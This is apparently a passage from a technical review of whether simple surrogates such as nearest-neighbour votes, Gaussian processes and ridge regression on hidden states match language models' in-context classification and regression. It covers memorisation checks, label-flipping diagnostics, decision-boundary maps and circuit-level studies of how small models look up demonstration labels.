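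What a model learned in training can affect its answers even when the inputs are mostly numbers. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B up to 100 examples and asked for a number, such as the price of a used car given its fuel economy and mileage. They compared four prompts: one with the real column names, one with generic names such as "Feature 1", one with the real names but random outputs, and one with no examples.

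The models did best with real names and examples together. Hiding the names or replacing them with names of unrelated quantities made the predictions worse. Examples with random outputs gave the worst results, and adding more of them made the results even worse. Nafar and colleagues conclude that models combine learning from the examples with retrieval from memory, in proportions that depend on the prompt. With more examples, models rely more on learning.

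Column names are a convenient test for surrogates because a regression on the numbers never uses them. If hiding the names changes the target model's predictions, the surrogate can't account for the change.

In a more extreme case, the model has memorised the test data itself. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested for this with well-known tables. In one of their four tests, they gave the model several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and asked for the next row word for word. Real measurements contain random variation, so a model that keeps reproducing them exactly must have been trained on them. GPT-4 could generate two classic datasets in full, one of iris flowers and one of wines. Passing such a test is strong evidence of memorisation, but a model that has memorised the data may still fail if the prompt does not elicit it.

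Bordt and colleagues then altered details that had little bearing on the correct class, such as individual digits or column names. Accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points on the memorised datasets and didn't fall on datasets that the models hadn't seen. Memorisation can have a far larger effect when the answer is a number. Given the last 20 values of the NASDAQ share index, GPT-4 predicted the next day's value with a typical error of 0.07% in 2020, a year covered by its training data. For 2022, after its training data ended, the error was 1.30%, slightly worse than the 1.20% from repeating the previous day's value.

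The text datasets in the surrogate experiments could have the same problem. SST-2 dates from 2013 and AG News from 2015, long before GPT-4o-mini, so copies may well have been in its training data. Even then, the model may not have memorised the labels. If it had, its agreement with a surrogate on these texts might not carry over to new ones, where only its general knowledge would help. Bordt and colleagues' methods suggest two checks. A researcher can test the surrogate on texts written after the model's training, or change names and dates that don't affect the label and see whether the target model's labels change more than the surrogate's.

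### Four prompts for one review

Combining the label experiments gives a diagnostic for a particular target model. For example, the four film reviews can serve as demonstrations, with "Warm, funny and terrific throughout" as the query. The three demonstrations that share the most words with the query include both favourable reviews, so a vote among them returns "positive" when the labels are true.

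| Demonstrations | Model follows the prompt | Model follows memory | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No examples to follow | Its zero-shot label: positive | No label |
| True labels | Demonstrated label: positive | Its zero-shot label: positive | Positive |
| Flipped labels | Reversed label: negative | Its zero-shot label: positive | Negative |
| Arbitrary labels (good = "bar", bad = "foo") | New label: bar | No basis for choosing "foo" or "bar" | Bar |

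Only the flipped labels put the prompt in direct conflict with the model's memory. If the model returns "positive" there, it has departed from the surrogate, and memory is the likely reason. The zero-shot prompt is needed to find out which label the model's memory favours, since this may not be the true label. The arbitrary labels show whether the model can learn a mapping when the label words don't contradict it. A model that fails under flipped labels but succeeds under arbitrary ones can learn from the demonstrations, but answers from memory when the two conflict.

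With true labels, all three columns say "positive", and many queries of this kind don't help. Suppose a model gives the surrogate's label on a share m of queries because of the demonstrations, and its zero-shot label on the rest. Let r be the share of queries on which the zero-shot label matches the surrogate's label under true demonstrations. With two labels, and assuming that these shares are independent, the agreement between model and surrogate is

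with true labels: A = m + (1 − m) · r

with flipped labels: A = m + (1 − m) · (1 − r).

If r is 0.9, the results for a model that mostly follows memory and one that mostly follows the prompt are:

| Share of queries on which the demonstrations decide (m) | Agreement, true labels | Agreement, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 82% |

The two models differ by only 6 percentage points under true labels, a gap that a change of dataset or surrogate could easily produce, but by 54 points under flipped labels.

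On AG News, the dataset that best supports the vote as a surrogate, GPT-4o-mini may be answering mostly from what it learned in training. The kappa between the vote and GPT-4o-mini is 0.87, but the kappa between the model's zero-shot labels and its labels with poor demonstrations is almost the same, at 0.86, so it may have needed the demonstrations for very few stories. Agreement with the vote would be high whether or not the model used them, because it can recognise the topics unaided and news stories on the same topic tend to be neighbours.

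Subtracting the two formulas gives an estimate of how often the demonstrations decide the label:

m = 1 − (agreement with true labels − agreement with flipped labels) / (2r − 1).

The researcher can measure r by comparing the model's zero-shot labels with the surrogate's. The estimate fails when r is close to 0.5. It also assumes that flipping the labels doesn't change how much the model relies on the demonstrations, which is doubtful because a model might follow demonstrations that fit what it learned in training and disregard ones that don't. With more than two labels, the model may also return answers that neither its training nor the demonstrations support, as Llama did on AG News.

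## Do surrogates fit better on numerical data, where the model knows less?

Simple surrogates match a language model about as well on points in a plane as on the easiest text datasets, and parametric memory can explain much less of the match than it can for text. They match the model poorly on tables with more columns, even when the columns have no meaningful names. So a lack of stored knowledge is not enough to make a language model easy to imitate.

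### Points in a plane

In these experiments, each demonstration is a pair of numbers with a label, such as "64 24" and "Bar", and the query is another pair. The model can't have learned from its training which label belongs to a given pair, so it has to rely on the demonstrations. The surrogate also gets exactly the same input as the target model. Researchers can measure the distance between two points directly, whereas with text they must first choose between word counts and embeddings to measure similarity.

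With only two dimensions, a researcher can also lay a grid over the whole plane, collect both classifiers' labels at every point and compare the two maps. An ordinary test set might miss places where the classifiers disagree.

In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) drew such maps for models ranging from a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. Each task had two classes, which were separated by a straight line, arranged as one circle inside another, or shaped like two interleaving half-moons. The prompts held up to 256 demonstrations, and each map took 2,500 queries.

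Accuracy on held-out points generally rose with the number of demonstrations, and Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were about as accurate as two standard classifiers, a support vector machine and a small neural network. But even on the straight-line task with 128 demonstrations, every model's map was fragmented, so a small change in one coordinate could change the label. Llama-2-7B's map stayed fragmented as the demonstrations increased from 8 to 256, and larger models did not have clearly smoother maps.

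The maps also changed with details that a surrogate ignores. Shuffling the same 32 demonstrations changed Llama-3-8B's map, which limits how faithful any surrogate that ignores order can be. Swapping the names "Foo" and "Bar" between the classes also flipped predictions, so even these labels were not quite neutral. Storing Llama-2-7B's weights with 4 bits each instead of 8 changed the label in areas where the model had been nearly undecided. A surrogate fitted only to the demonstrations cannot match both versions in those areas.

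Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye and did not count how many grid points a surrogate would have matched. They found that further training on straight-line tasks alone made Llama-3-8B's fragmented maps smoother, even on circles, half-moons and tasks with three or four classes.

### What a jagged boundary does to a surrogate

A surrogate with a smooth boundary can match a jagged map on most points and still fail where it matters. Suppose it agrees with the target model on 98% of points far from the boundary and on 60% of points in a band around it. If the band covers a fifth of the grid, overall agreement is

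0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60 ≈ 0.90.

Most test points drawn from the two classes fall well inside them. If only 5% land in the band, agreement rises to 96%, even though neither classifier has changed. But the surrogate is only slightly better than chance within the band, which is the region that matters to someone asking what would have changed the label.

A nearest-neighbour map with k = 1 can also be jagged, but each connected patch of "Foo" must contain at least one "Foo" demonstration, because every point takes the label of the closest demonstration. A researcher can therefore check the target model's map for patches of "Foo" that contain no "Foo" demonstration. In those patches, the model is not following the nearest demonstration, even if overall agreement is high.

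### Matching a newer model point by point

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 twenty two-dimensional classification tasks, each with 60 labelled points, and asked it to label a grid of 400 points. They repeated this ten times, reordering the grid points each time, and took the majority label at each point. They then compared these labels with those of 252 configured classifiers.

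The closest match was a Gaussian process, which agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the grid points. Like kernel regression, a Gaussian process lets similar demonstrations count for more, but it also considers how similar they are to one another. For a numerical output, its prediction is

ŷ = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

where k* lists the query's similarity to each demonstration, K holds the similarities among the demonstrations, σ² is the assumed noise, I is the identity matrix and y lists the demonstrated outputs. When the assumed noise is low, two nearly identical demonstrations count for little more than one, whereas kernel regression would count them twice. Classification adds a step that turns the score into a probability.

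A plain nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1 agreed on 91.0%. The gap is about 48 of the 8,000 grid points, and the winner's score is inflated because it was chosen as the best of 252 classifiers on those same points. The nearest-neighbour rule is far easier to inspect, since each label comes from one demonstration. The Gaussian process's disagreements with Claude clustered near the boundaries, as the band example would suggest. The classifiers that best matched another model, Qwen3-235B, were also distance-based, though they were not the same classifiers.

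The 91% agreement is as high as the kNN vote's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on AG News, but stored knowledge is less likely to explain it here. Some of it may still arise because both classifiers are right, since any competent method would label well-separated clusters in much the same way. Agreement on the checkerboards and spirals, where 60 points barely reveal the pattern, would be more informative than the average over all twenty tasks.

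These results look very different from the fragmented maps of 2024, and a stronger model is probably only part of the reason. Taking the majority label over ten runs removes stray labels that would appear in a single run. Garnelo and Czarnecki also requested 100 labels per prompt, which lets a model keep neighbouring answers consistent, whereas Zhao and colleagues requested one. Garnelo and Czarnecki shuffled the queries between runs but not the demonstrations, so their results don't show whether Claude is less sensitive to demonstration order than the older models were.

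### Predicting numbers instead of labels

In other studies, the language model predicts a number rather than a class, so the task is regression and a kNN surrogate averages its neighbours' outputs. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave language models 50 examples of a numerical function and compared their errors with those of 70 kNN variants, which combined seven values of k, two weightings and five distance measures. On every dataset but one, the nine most accurate methods were all language models. On the exception, the standard test function Friedman #1, only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat the kNN variants.

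Vacareanu and colleagues suggest that the models may be doing something more complex than kNN. Part of the gap in error exists simply because a kNN average can't go above the highest output in the prompt or below the lowest, which is a handicap when the function is a straight line. The models' predictions do differ from those of every kNN variant tested, because identical predictions would have identical errors, but the result doesn't show by how much.

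As with accuracies, comparing errors is weaker evidence than matching predictions, but it does set limits. If two methods have mean absolute errors a and b on the same queries, the average distance D between their predictions satisfies

|a − b| ≤ D ≤ a + b.

On a linear task with three inputs, only one of which mattered, the mean error was 0.14 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.12 for linear regression and 5.32 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Claude's predictions were therefore within 0.26 of the linear regression's on average, and at least 5.18 from the forest's. Linear regression is a close surrogate here simply because both were nearly right. On a dataset of house prices, the error was 5.08 for Claude and 4.30 for gradient boosting, another tree-based method. Their predictions could have differed by 0.78 to 9.38 on average, so the similar errors are little evidence that gradient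 boosting is a faithful surrogate for Claude.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen-3 models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on functions drawn at random from known Gaussian processes. Gaussian-process regression therefore gave a practical estimate of the lowest achievable error. With up to 49 demonstrations, the models' errors approached this estimate and stayed well below the expected error of copying the nearest demonstration's output.

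Beating the copying rule is weak evidence, because a model could match or beat the rule without using the inputs at all. In the stated set-up, the noise added to each output has the same variance as the function itself, so copying a neighbour at zero distance gives the same expected error as always answering with the functions' average. Copying a more distant neighbour gives a larger error. Closeness to the Gaussian process is better evidence, but it is still a comparison of errors.

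Akata and colleagues came closer to testing fidelity by calculating the probability of the language models' predictions under Gaussian processes with different kernels. For functions of one variable, kernels that produce rough, irregular functions gave the highest probabilities. However, a rough kernel spreads its probability over a wider range of outputs, and it also scored highest on predictions from a smooth Gaussian process. Correcting for this moved some of the language models' results towards smoother kernels, so the analysis does not reliably show which kernel a surrogate should use.

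### Rows of a table

Real tables usually have more than two columns, and surrogates match Claude much less closely on these wider tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki repeated their comparison on nine real datasets and two synthetic ones, with 4 to 60 columns. The best of the 252 classifiers agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of rows, and the thirtieth best on 64.0%. Claude was right on about 64% of rows, so a surrogate that always returned the true label would have agreed with it almost as often as the best classifier did.

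Column names can't explain the drop, because the prompts headed each column with a bare number. To test the number of columns on its own, the researchers took the two-dimensional tasks and spread the same information over as many as 64 columns. The standard classifiers did as well as before or better, while Claude's accuracy fell steeply. Rounding the values to one decimal place made no difference on the real tables, and Claude could find and copy the answer when one of up to 60 columns contained it. Its difficulty seems to lie in combining columns rather than in reading them. (Garnelo works for a company that builds specialised models for tables, and so has an interest in this conclusion.)

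Claude might still be following a simple rule and guessing on some rows. To test this, Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced a share z of each classifier's labels with the most common label, tuning z to the number of columns. Agreement rose by at most 0.64 percentage points, and they conclude that noise of this kind doesn't explain Claude's predictions. The test can't support that. If the classifier's agreement with Claude is A, and that of always giving the most common label is M, the expected agreement of the mixture is

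(1 − z) · A + z · M,

which never exceeds the larger of A and M. Even if Claude followed the nearest neighbour on most rows and guessed on the rest, random noise in the surrogate would not fall on the same rows. Repeated runs on the same table would be more informative, because they would show how often Claude agrees with itself.

The 64.8% excludes four well-known datasets on which Claude seemed to know the answers. The researchers removed every row of one class from the demonstrations, then asked Claude to label those rows. A surrogate fitted to the demonstrations must score zero on this test, because it never sees the missing label. Claude recovered the labels almost perfectly for two datasets, on iris flowers and breast tumours, and largely recovered them for two others. Garnelo and Czarnecki call this direct evidence of memorisation, but the prompt mentioned classes 0 and 1, so Claude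 could also have noticed that the rows were unfamiliar and inferred which label was missing.

Meaningful column names let a language model apply more general knowledge, such as that high blood sugar points to diabetes, which a surrogate fitted to the numbers can't use. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such knowledge predicts labels on 32 real datasets. Its score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.71 or 0.72 with no labelled examples, and TabPFN-3 Plus, a network built for tables, averaged 0.73 or 0.75 with 16, depending on which of the paper's figures is used.

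The zero-shot scores are somewhat inflated because Grushina and colleagues replaced any score below 0.5 with 1 minus that score, so even guessing would average above 0.5. On eight datasets published after October 2024, GPT-4o-mini still averaged 0.66, which suggests it did not rely only on memorised rows.

They also gave the models demonstrations with and without the real column names and a description of the task. Including both reduced the number of demonstrations the models needed, but including only one could work worse than including neither. Hiding only the names is therefore not a clean way to remove stored knowledge. A fidelity test on tables should compare the full prompt with one that omits both the names and the description, keeping the rows and demonstrations the same.

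## Does the model compute anything like these surrogates inside?

To some extent it does. In small open models, researchers have found components that look up the demonstrations of the query's class and copy their labels, much as a kernel regression would. These models also have components with no counterpart in a vote or a regression, which suggest some reasons why the surrogates fail.

### Attention as a weighted average

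A language model passes text through many layers, and in each layer several attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At a given token, a head compares a search vector q (usually called the query vector) with a key vector kᵢ from every token so far, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Its output is the average of those tokens' value vectors vᵢ under these weights. Leaving out a scaling factor,

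output = Σ vᵢ exp(q · kᵢ) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ).

An attention head's output has the form of kernel regression, with value vectors in place of labels and exp(q · kᵢ) as the kernel. If the keys described the demonstrated texts and the values held their labels, the head would output a similarity-weighted average of the labels. But every attention head has this form, including heads that track grammar or punctuation, so the formula alone is no evidence that a model classifies this way. The relevant evidence is what the keys and values contain, and how the model's predicted label changes when a researcher alters them.

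### Reading labels off one attention head

The 2023 kernel-regression theory of Han and colleagues rests on a theorem and an experiment. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that predicts from the exact statistics of its training text. It assumes that hidden Markov models, simple generators that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step, produced this text. It also assumes that each task starts from its own state, that the separator between demonstrations always marks a fresh start, and that the tasks differ enough for the predictor to distinguish them.

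Under these assumptions, the ideal predictor's label probabilities get closer to those of a kernel regression as the number of demonstrations n grows. The kernel measures how similarly two texts would move the generator between its states. Part of the gap between the two predictions shrinks about as fast as 1/√n, and the rest remains as long as the task's texts differ from the training text as a whole.

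Film reviews don't come from such a generator, and the theorem doesn't show that training leads a real model to perform this computation. Han and colleagues connect the computation to attention by what they call a "loose analogy", in which keys stand for the texts and values for the labels.

Their experiment used GPT-J, which has 448 attention heads. For each head, they took the largest attention weight that the last token of the prompt gave to any token of a demonstration. They averaged the demonstrations' labels using these weights and compared the result with the label GPT-J predicted. On SST-2, the best head's average matched GPT-J on 89.2% of the sentences according to the paper's text, but its results table gives 86.4%.

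Each figure comes from the best of 448 heads, so it may partly reflect luck. The head that did best across all six datasets matched GPT-J on 81.7% of SST-2 examples and on 62% to 74% of examples in each of the other datasets. The results for MNLI, which tests how two sentences are logically related, are inconsistent. GPT-J was right on 38.3% of the examples and the best head's average on 97.4%, so the two could agree on at most 41% (38.3% where both were right plus 2.6% where both were wrong), but the reported agreement is 63%.

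When Han and colleagues ran kernel regression on SST-2 using two standard sentence-embedding models to measure similarity, it scored only 50% and 52%, no better than guessing. With the best head's attention weights, it scored 79%. The attention weights may work better because earlier layers have already processed the query. If those layers have judged the review to be positive, the head might attend to the positive demonstrations, and its weighted average of the demonstration labels would match GPT-J's label without having produced it. Han and colleagues observed the attention weights but did not change them, so their experiment can't rule this out.

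Han and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain the effects of demonstration order or the models' robustness to random labels. They attribute both to "implicit reasoning" that would have to supplement the kernel regression.

### Tracing the lookup step by step

Changing a model's internal values gives stronger evidence. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao did this with three open base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each prompt listed short sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label such as "foo" or "bar", and ended with an unlabelled sentence and an arrow. They measured the margin, which is the log-odds of the correct label against the other one. At a margin of 2, the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

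Their main technique is activation patching. They take two prompts that differ in one place, run the model on both, and copy selected internal values from one run into the other. If the margin moves towards that of the other prompt, the copied values carried the difference. The results suggest the following sequence:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each demonstrated sentence into the label token that follows it. The label token then holds the class as its key and the label as its value.
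2. Other heads work out the class of the query at the final arrow.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers, the "readers", compare the query's class with the stored keys and collect the labels where the two match.
4. About two dozen heads, the "brakes", push against the label that appeared most recently.
5. The last layers turn the result into label probabilities.

If the demonstrations are the film reviews, labelled "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive, the query "A terrific cast, wasted on a dull script" would count as negative by the second step. The readers would then attend to the two "foo" tokens and copy "foo".

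These are the main results for Qwen3-4B. Each row that involves copying also gives the full effect of the change to the prompt.

| Change to the prompt or the model | Change in margin | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels throughout (full effect −7.18), copy eight readers' values at the label tokens | −2.16 | Copying their keys instead: +0.56 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class (full effect −2.87), copy the same readers' keys | −0.55 | Copying their values instead: +0.10 |
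| Replace the query with one of the other class (full effect −1.33), copy the output of two heads | −0.53 | Two random heads: less than 0.05 |
| Remove 20 readers | −0.74 | 20 random heads: +0.02 |
| Remove 24 brakes | +1.39 | 24 random heads: +0.22 |

The first two rows match the analogy with kernel regression. The labels affect the answer through the values, and the sentences affect it through the keys. Eight readers account for only part of either effect, but the keys and values at the label tokens across layers 21 to 29 together account for −2.35 of the −2.87 effect of changing a sentence.

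As a control, Gao and Gao replaced a demonstration with a different sentence of the same class and length, and the margin moved by only 0.08 on average. The lookup therefore seems to use a very coarse kernel, which distinguishes the query's class from the other class and little else. In these models, almost any review of the same class would have worked as well as the one most similar to the query. This matters for a kNN surrogate, which might explain a label by pointing to that one review.

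The class itself comes from what the model learned in training. Some rules, such as whether a word's third letter is a particular one, never worked as keys, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. For these rules, Gao and Gao could not find the class in the model's internal vectors. When they wrote the class into the vectors by hand, accuracy on one such rule rose from 50% to 71%. A logistic regression with suitable features could learn that rule from the demonstrations, so it would give correct labels that the target model can't give.

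### No single head decides

Removing any one reader from Qwen3-4B had an effect of at most 0.09. No head adds more than 0.2 to the margin directly, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. In practice, half of the change from replacing the query came from 14 heads and 80% from 46. This qualifies the GPT-J result, because a single head's attention can favour the right class, and so predict the model's label fairly well, while contributing almost nothing to that label.

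To test whether the named heads are enough, Gao and Gao left them running at the final arrow and replaced the output of every other head there with its output on a comparable prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin. Adding 110 more, which they had identified using prompts with ordinary words as labels, raised the average margin to more than twice that of the intact model. A random set of 189 heads kept almost none of the margin.

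The larger set is therefore sufficient for the task, but it is far from an exact copy of the model. It is also hard to interpret because it contains 189 heads, about a sixth of the 1,152 in Qwen3-4B. The test results also depend on the source of the replacement values. When these came from ordinary text instead of comparable prompts, an earlier set of 67 named heads did no better than a random set.

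### What the lookup has that a vote lacks

A vote returns a label from the first demonstration, but Qwen3-4B retrieved the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six. Gao and Gao trace this to a signal that switches the lookup on when some label has occurred more than once. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy no label. Adding the signal to prompts with four different labels raised the margin by 0.58. Llama-3.2-3B has a weaker version, and returned a label on 67% of such prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B.

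The switch may exist because a label that occurs only once is poor evidence of a rule. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task, and the signal developed only in the models for which lookup didn't help when labels never repeated. A surrogate could imitate the switch by giving no answer until a label repeats.

The brakes explain part of the model's order sensitivity, which a vote lacks. On average they roughly cancel the readers' bias toward later demonstrations, but they often do so poorly on individual prompts. Shuffling twelve demonstrations moved the margin by more than 1 on half of the prompts. When Gao and Gao removed the brakes, the model became biased toward whichever label came last.

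These parts differ from model to model. In Qwen3-4B, two heads account for 40% of the effect of the query's class, while in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the effect is spread over many heads. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels lowered Qwen3-4B's margin on prompts with repeats but raised SmolLM3-3B's by 0.90, apparently because the same heads also carry other information. The experiments cover short sentences, mostly two classes, and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how the largest systems of 2026 label a text.

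### A formula for the readers' attention

Gao and Gao also fitted a formula to the share of attention that each reader gives to the demonstrations of the query's class. If n of the N demonstrations belong to that class, the share is

m = n · eᴸ / (n · eᴸ + (N − n) + C).

Here eᴸ is the weight of a matching demonstration relative to a non-matching one, and C is the combined weight of the first token and the rest of the prompt. Without C, this would be a kernel regression whose kernel takes only two values. C reduces the total attention on the labels but doesn't change which label gets more.

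The formula fit the prompts used to estimate it well. These had twelve demonstrations and two to six classes, and the error was at most 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. That is a loose standard for the many heads that give the matching demonstrations only a few hundredths of their attention. Predictions on new prompts are a better test, and with one demonstration per class, their median error was 0.07 in Qwen3-4B and 0.04 in Llama-3.2-3B.

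With eighteen demonstrations, the formula failed. The median errors were 0.15 and 0.13, about twice the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set, and the predictions were too high for more than 90% of the heads. For example, if eᴸ is 4 and C is 10, the formula gives six matching demonstrations out of twelve a share of 24/40, or 0.60, and nine out of eighteen a share of 36/55, or 0.65, because C is a smaller part of the total in a longer prompt. In the real models, however, the first token kept a nearly fixed share of each head's attention, about 0.35 for the sharpest readers in Qwen3-4B, and the matching demonstrations divided a nearly fixed share among themselves.

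The failure is probably stronger evidence against the constant C than against the weighted average. A plain kernel regression gives nine matching demonstrations out of eighteen the same share as six out of twelve. Gao and Gao describe the fixed shares but say they can't yet explain them.

### Word meaning takes another route

To measure how much the meaning of the label words contributes, Gao and Gao wrote the same prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and again with the two words exchanged. The demonstrations support the correct answer in both versions, while the meaning of the words supports it in one and opposes it in the other. If R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows word meaning, then

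margin with meaningful labels = R + P

margin with exchanged labels = R − P.

For Qwen3-4B, the two margins were 5.40 and 0.35, which gives an R of about 2.87 and a P of about 2.52. On this continuous scale, the demonstrations and the word meanings nearly cancel when the labels are flipped, with the demonstrations slightly stronger. R and P were also similar in size in the other two models. Across four sizes of Qwen3, P fell from 1.03 times R at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.73 times R at 8 billion.

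R depends on the same kinds of readers and brakes, but P seems to arise mostly outside the lookup. Disabling most of the layers that process each token separately reduced the margin by 3.8 with meaningful labels and by only 1.1 with arbitrary ones. The separation is incomplete because other late heads suppress the influence of word meaning. Removing them raised P by about 2 in all three models.

A surrogate fitted to the demonstrations has no term for P, and better text embeddings or a different kernel wouldn't supply one. The surrogate would need a separate term for the label words, and the demonstrations contain no information about how large that term should be.

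### Lookup or gradient descent?

A rival theory is that attention layers train a small model on the examples in the prompt by gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used to train neural networks. According to Gao and Gao, work by Akyürek and colleagues and by von Oswald and colleagues shows that attention can carry out gradient descent or ridge regression for linear regression. Han and colleagues object that these constructions mostly assume linear tasks with inputs one token long, and that the models tested on them were trained on synthetic data rather than ordinary text. Gao and Gao found nothing resembling a gradient step in their three models. However, the two theories overlap. If a linear model starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size η on squared error, its prediction for a new input x is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x), a sum of labels weighted by similarity.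 Evidence of a similarity-weighted lookup therefore doesn't exclude a single gradient step, although it counts against a longer series.

### A regression fitted to the hidden states

Whichever theory is right, a researcher can fit a surrogate to the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes at each token. In *DETAIL* (2024), Zhou, Lin and colleagues do this to find out which demonstrations help or harm an answer. The method takes four steps:

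1. Run the target model once on the full prompt.
2. Take the hidden state at the last token before each label, from a middle layer.
3. Fit a ridge regression, a linear model with a squared penalty, that predicts the demonstrations' labels from these vectors.
4. Calculate how the regression's error on the query would change if a given demonstration counted slightly more.

The last step uses an influence function, a standard tool for tracing a prediction back to training examples. Let m be a hidden state, B the regression's weights, y a label coded as a number, and r = B · m − y the error. Let H be the sum of mmᵀ over the demonstrations plus λI, where λ is the penalty and I the identity matrix. Up to a constant factor, the influence of demonstration i on query q is

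gqᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ, where g = r · m + λB.

A high score means the demonstration helps the regression predict the query's label. The regression's prediction has the same form as the Gaussian-process formula that came closest to Claude's labels on points in a plane. Dot products between hidden states serve as the similarities, and λ serves as the noise. Unlike in that formula, the features come from the target model after it has processed the whole prompt, so they can reflect the order of the demonstrations and whatever the model learned in training.

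Zhou and colleagues replaced the labels with letters to prevent the models from answering from memory. They then removed 10 of the 20 demonstrations in each prompt and measured accuracy. Llama-2-13B's accuracy on AG News was 26% without the 10 highest-scoring demonstrations, 60% without the 10 lowest-scoring ones, and 50% without 10 chosen at random.

Part of this seemingly large gap may arise because the score uses the query's true label. With four classes and 20 demonstrations, the ten highest-scoring demonstrations may include nearly all those with the correct letter, and removing them would make the model unlikely to return that letter. A control that removes demonstrations sharing the query's label, without using hidden states, would show how much of the gap remains.

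Another of their tests avoids this problem. They gave five of the 20 demonstrations wrong labels, calculated the scores on 20 validation examples, removed the ten lowest-scoring demonstrations and measured accuracy on 120 other queries. These are the results for Vicuna-7B:

| Dataset | Removal by influence score | Random removal | Removal by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subj (subjective or objective sentences) | 74.7% | 65.4% | 66.5% |
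| SST-2 | 60.7% | 46.9% | 47.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 55.5% | 45.7% | 43.5% |
| AG News | 41.2% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

The scores help clean up a prompt, but it is less clear that they explain a particular model. When Zhou and colleagues used scores calculated on Vicuna-7B to choose demonstrations for GPT-3.5, accuracy was on average 18 percentage points higher than with random choices. The calculation did not use GPT-3.5's hidden states, so the scores must largely reflect something both models respond to, such as which demonstrations have wrong labels. These tests also don't show how often the ridge regression gives the same label as the target model.

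### The same idea with thousands of rows

Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, adapted the method to tabular foundation models. These are neural networks trained to label rows of a table from labelled rows supplied as context, so they learn in context but aren't language models. The ridge regression is the same, but the influence score is simpler because it leaves λB out of g:

influence of i on q = (mqᵀ H⁻¹ mᵢ) · (rq · rᵢ).

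The first factor measures how similar the two rows are, and the second shows whether the regression's errors on them have the same sign. For example, suppose three demonstrations all have the one-number hidden state 1, with labels +1, +1 and −1. With λ = 1, H is 4 and B is 0.25, so the errors are −0.75, −0.75 and +1.25. For a query with hidden state 1 and label +1, the first two demonstrations each have an influence of +0.14 and the third has −0.23. The third also has the largest influence on itself, 0.39 compared with 0.14 for each of the others, which suggests it may be mislabelled.

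Benihaddadene and colleagues compared such scores with the effect of deleting each row and rerunning the model. Across 38 datasets with a fifth of the labels corrupted, the rank correlation for a row's influence on itself was 0.79 on one tabular model, TabDPT, and 0.67 on another, TabICL. For a row's average influence on other queries, which matters more for explaining their labels, the correlation on TabICL was only 0.33.

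They report correlations of −0.06 and −0.11 for *DETAIL* and attribute the difference partly to the term λB. When that term is included, deleting a demonstration also deletes the regression's penalty, so the score measures something different. The point about the formula is sound, but the comparison may be unfair. Zhou and colleagues had set λ to 10⁻⁹ for finding wrong labels, while Benihaddadene and colleagues ran their method with λ = 10. With thousands of rows and a penalty as small as 10⁻⁹, the extra term would almost disappear and the two formulas would give nearly the same scores.

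Moving the simpler score back to language models would be difficult. The score assumes that deleting one demonstration leaves the hidden states of the others unchanged. In TabICL, a deletion changed them by about 0.5% of their length with 4,096 rows and by 2.9% with 512, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rows. Extrapolating this trend to a prompt with 20 demonstrations gives a change of at least 70%. A language model may behave differently, but the assumption needs testing there.

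A short prompt also makes the calculation itself less accurate. The score estimates the effect of deleting a demonstration from the effect of a very small change in its weight. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the leverage h = mᵢᵀ H⁻¹ mᵢ, which measures how strongly a demonstration determines its own prediction. According to Benihaddadene and colleagues' formula, deleting a demonstration actually changes the regression's error on it by (1 − h/2)/(1 − h)² times its self-influence, or about 1.2 times at h = 0.1 and 55 times at h = 0.9. Leverages approach 1 when there are fewer demonstrations than vector entries and the penalty is small.

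### What internal evidence adds to label agreement

Label agreement alone cannot establish whether a model looked up the demonstrations, answered from parametric memory or did both. Patching can separate these two sources because it changes one at a time. In the three small models, it shows that a lookup does occur, so a similarity-weighted surrogate resembles something they compute and doesn't just imitate their outputs. On meaningful labels, however, the lookup accounts for only about half of the margin.

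Internal evidence also suggests experiments that need only the model's outputs and would therefore work on closed models. If a researcher replaces the nearest demonstration with another of the same class, a vote that gives much more weight to close neighbours may change its label, while a model that uses the coarse lookup should usually keep it. Prompts in which each label occurs once would test for the switch, and moving a label to the end of the prompt would test for a recency effect.

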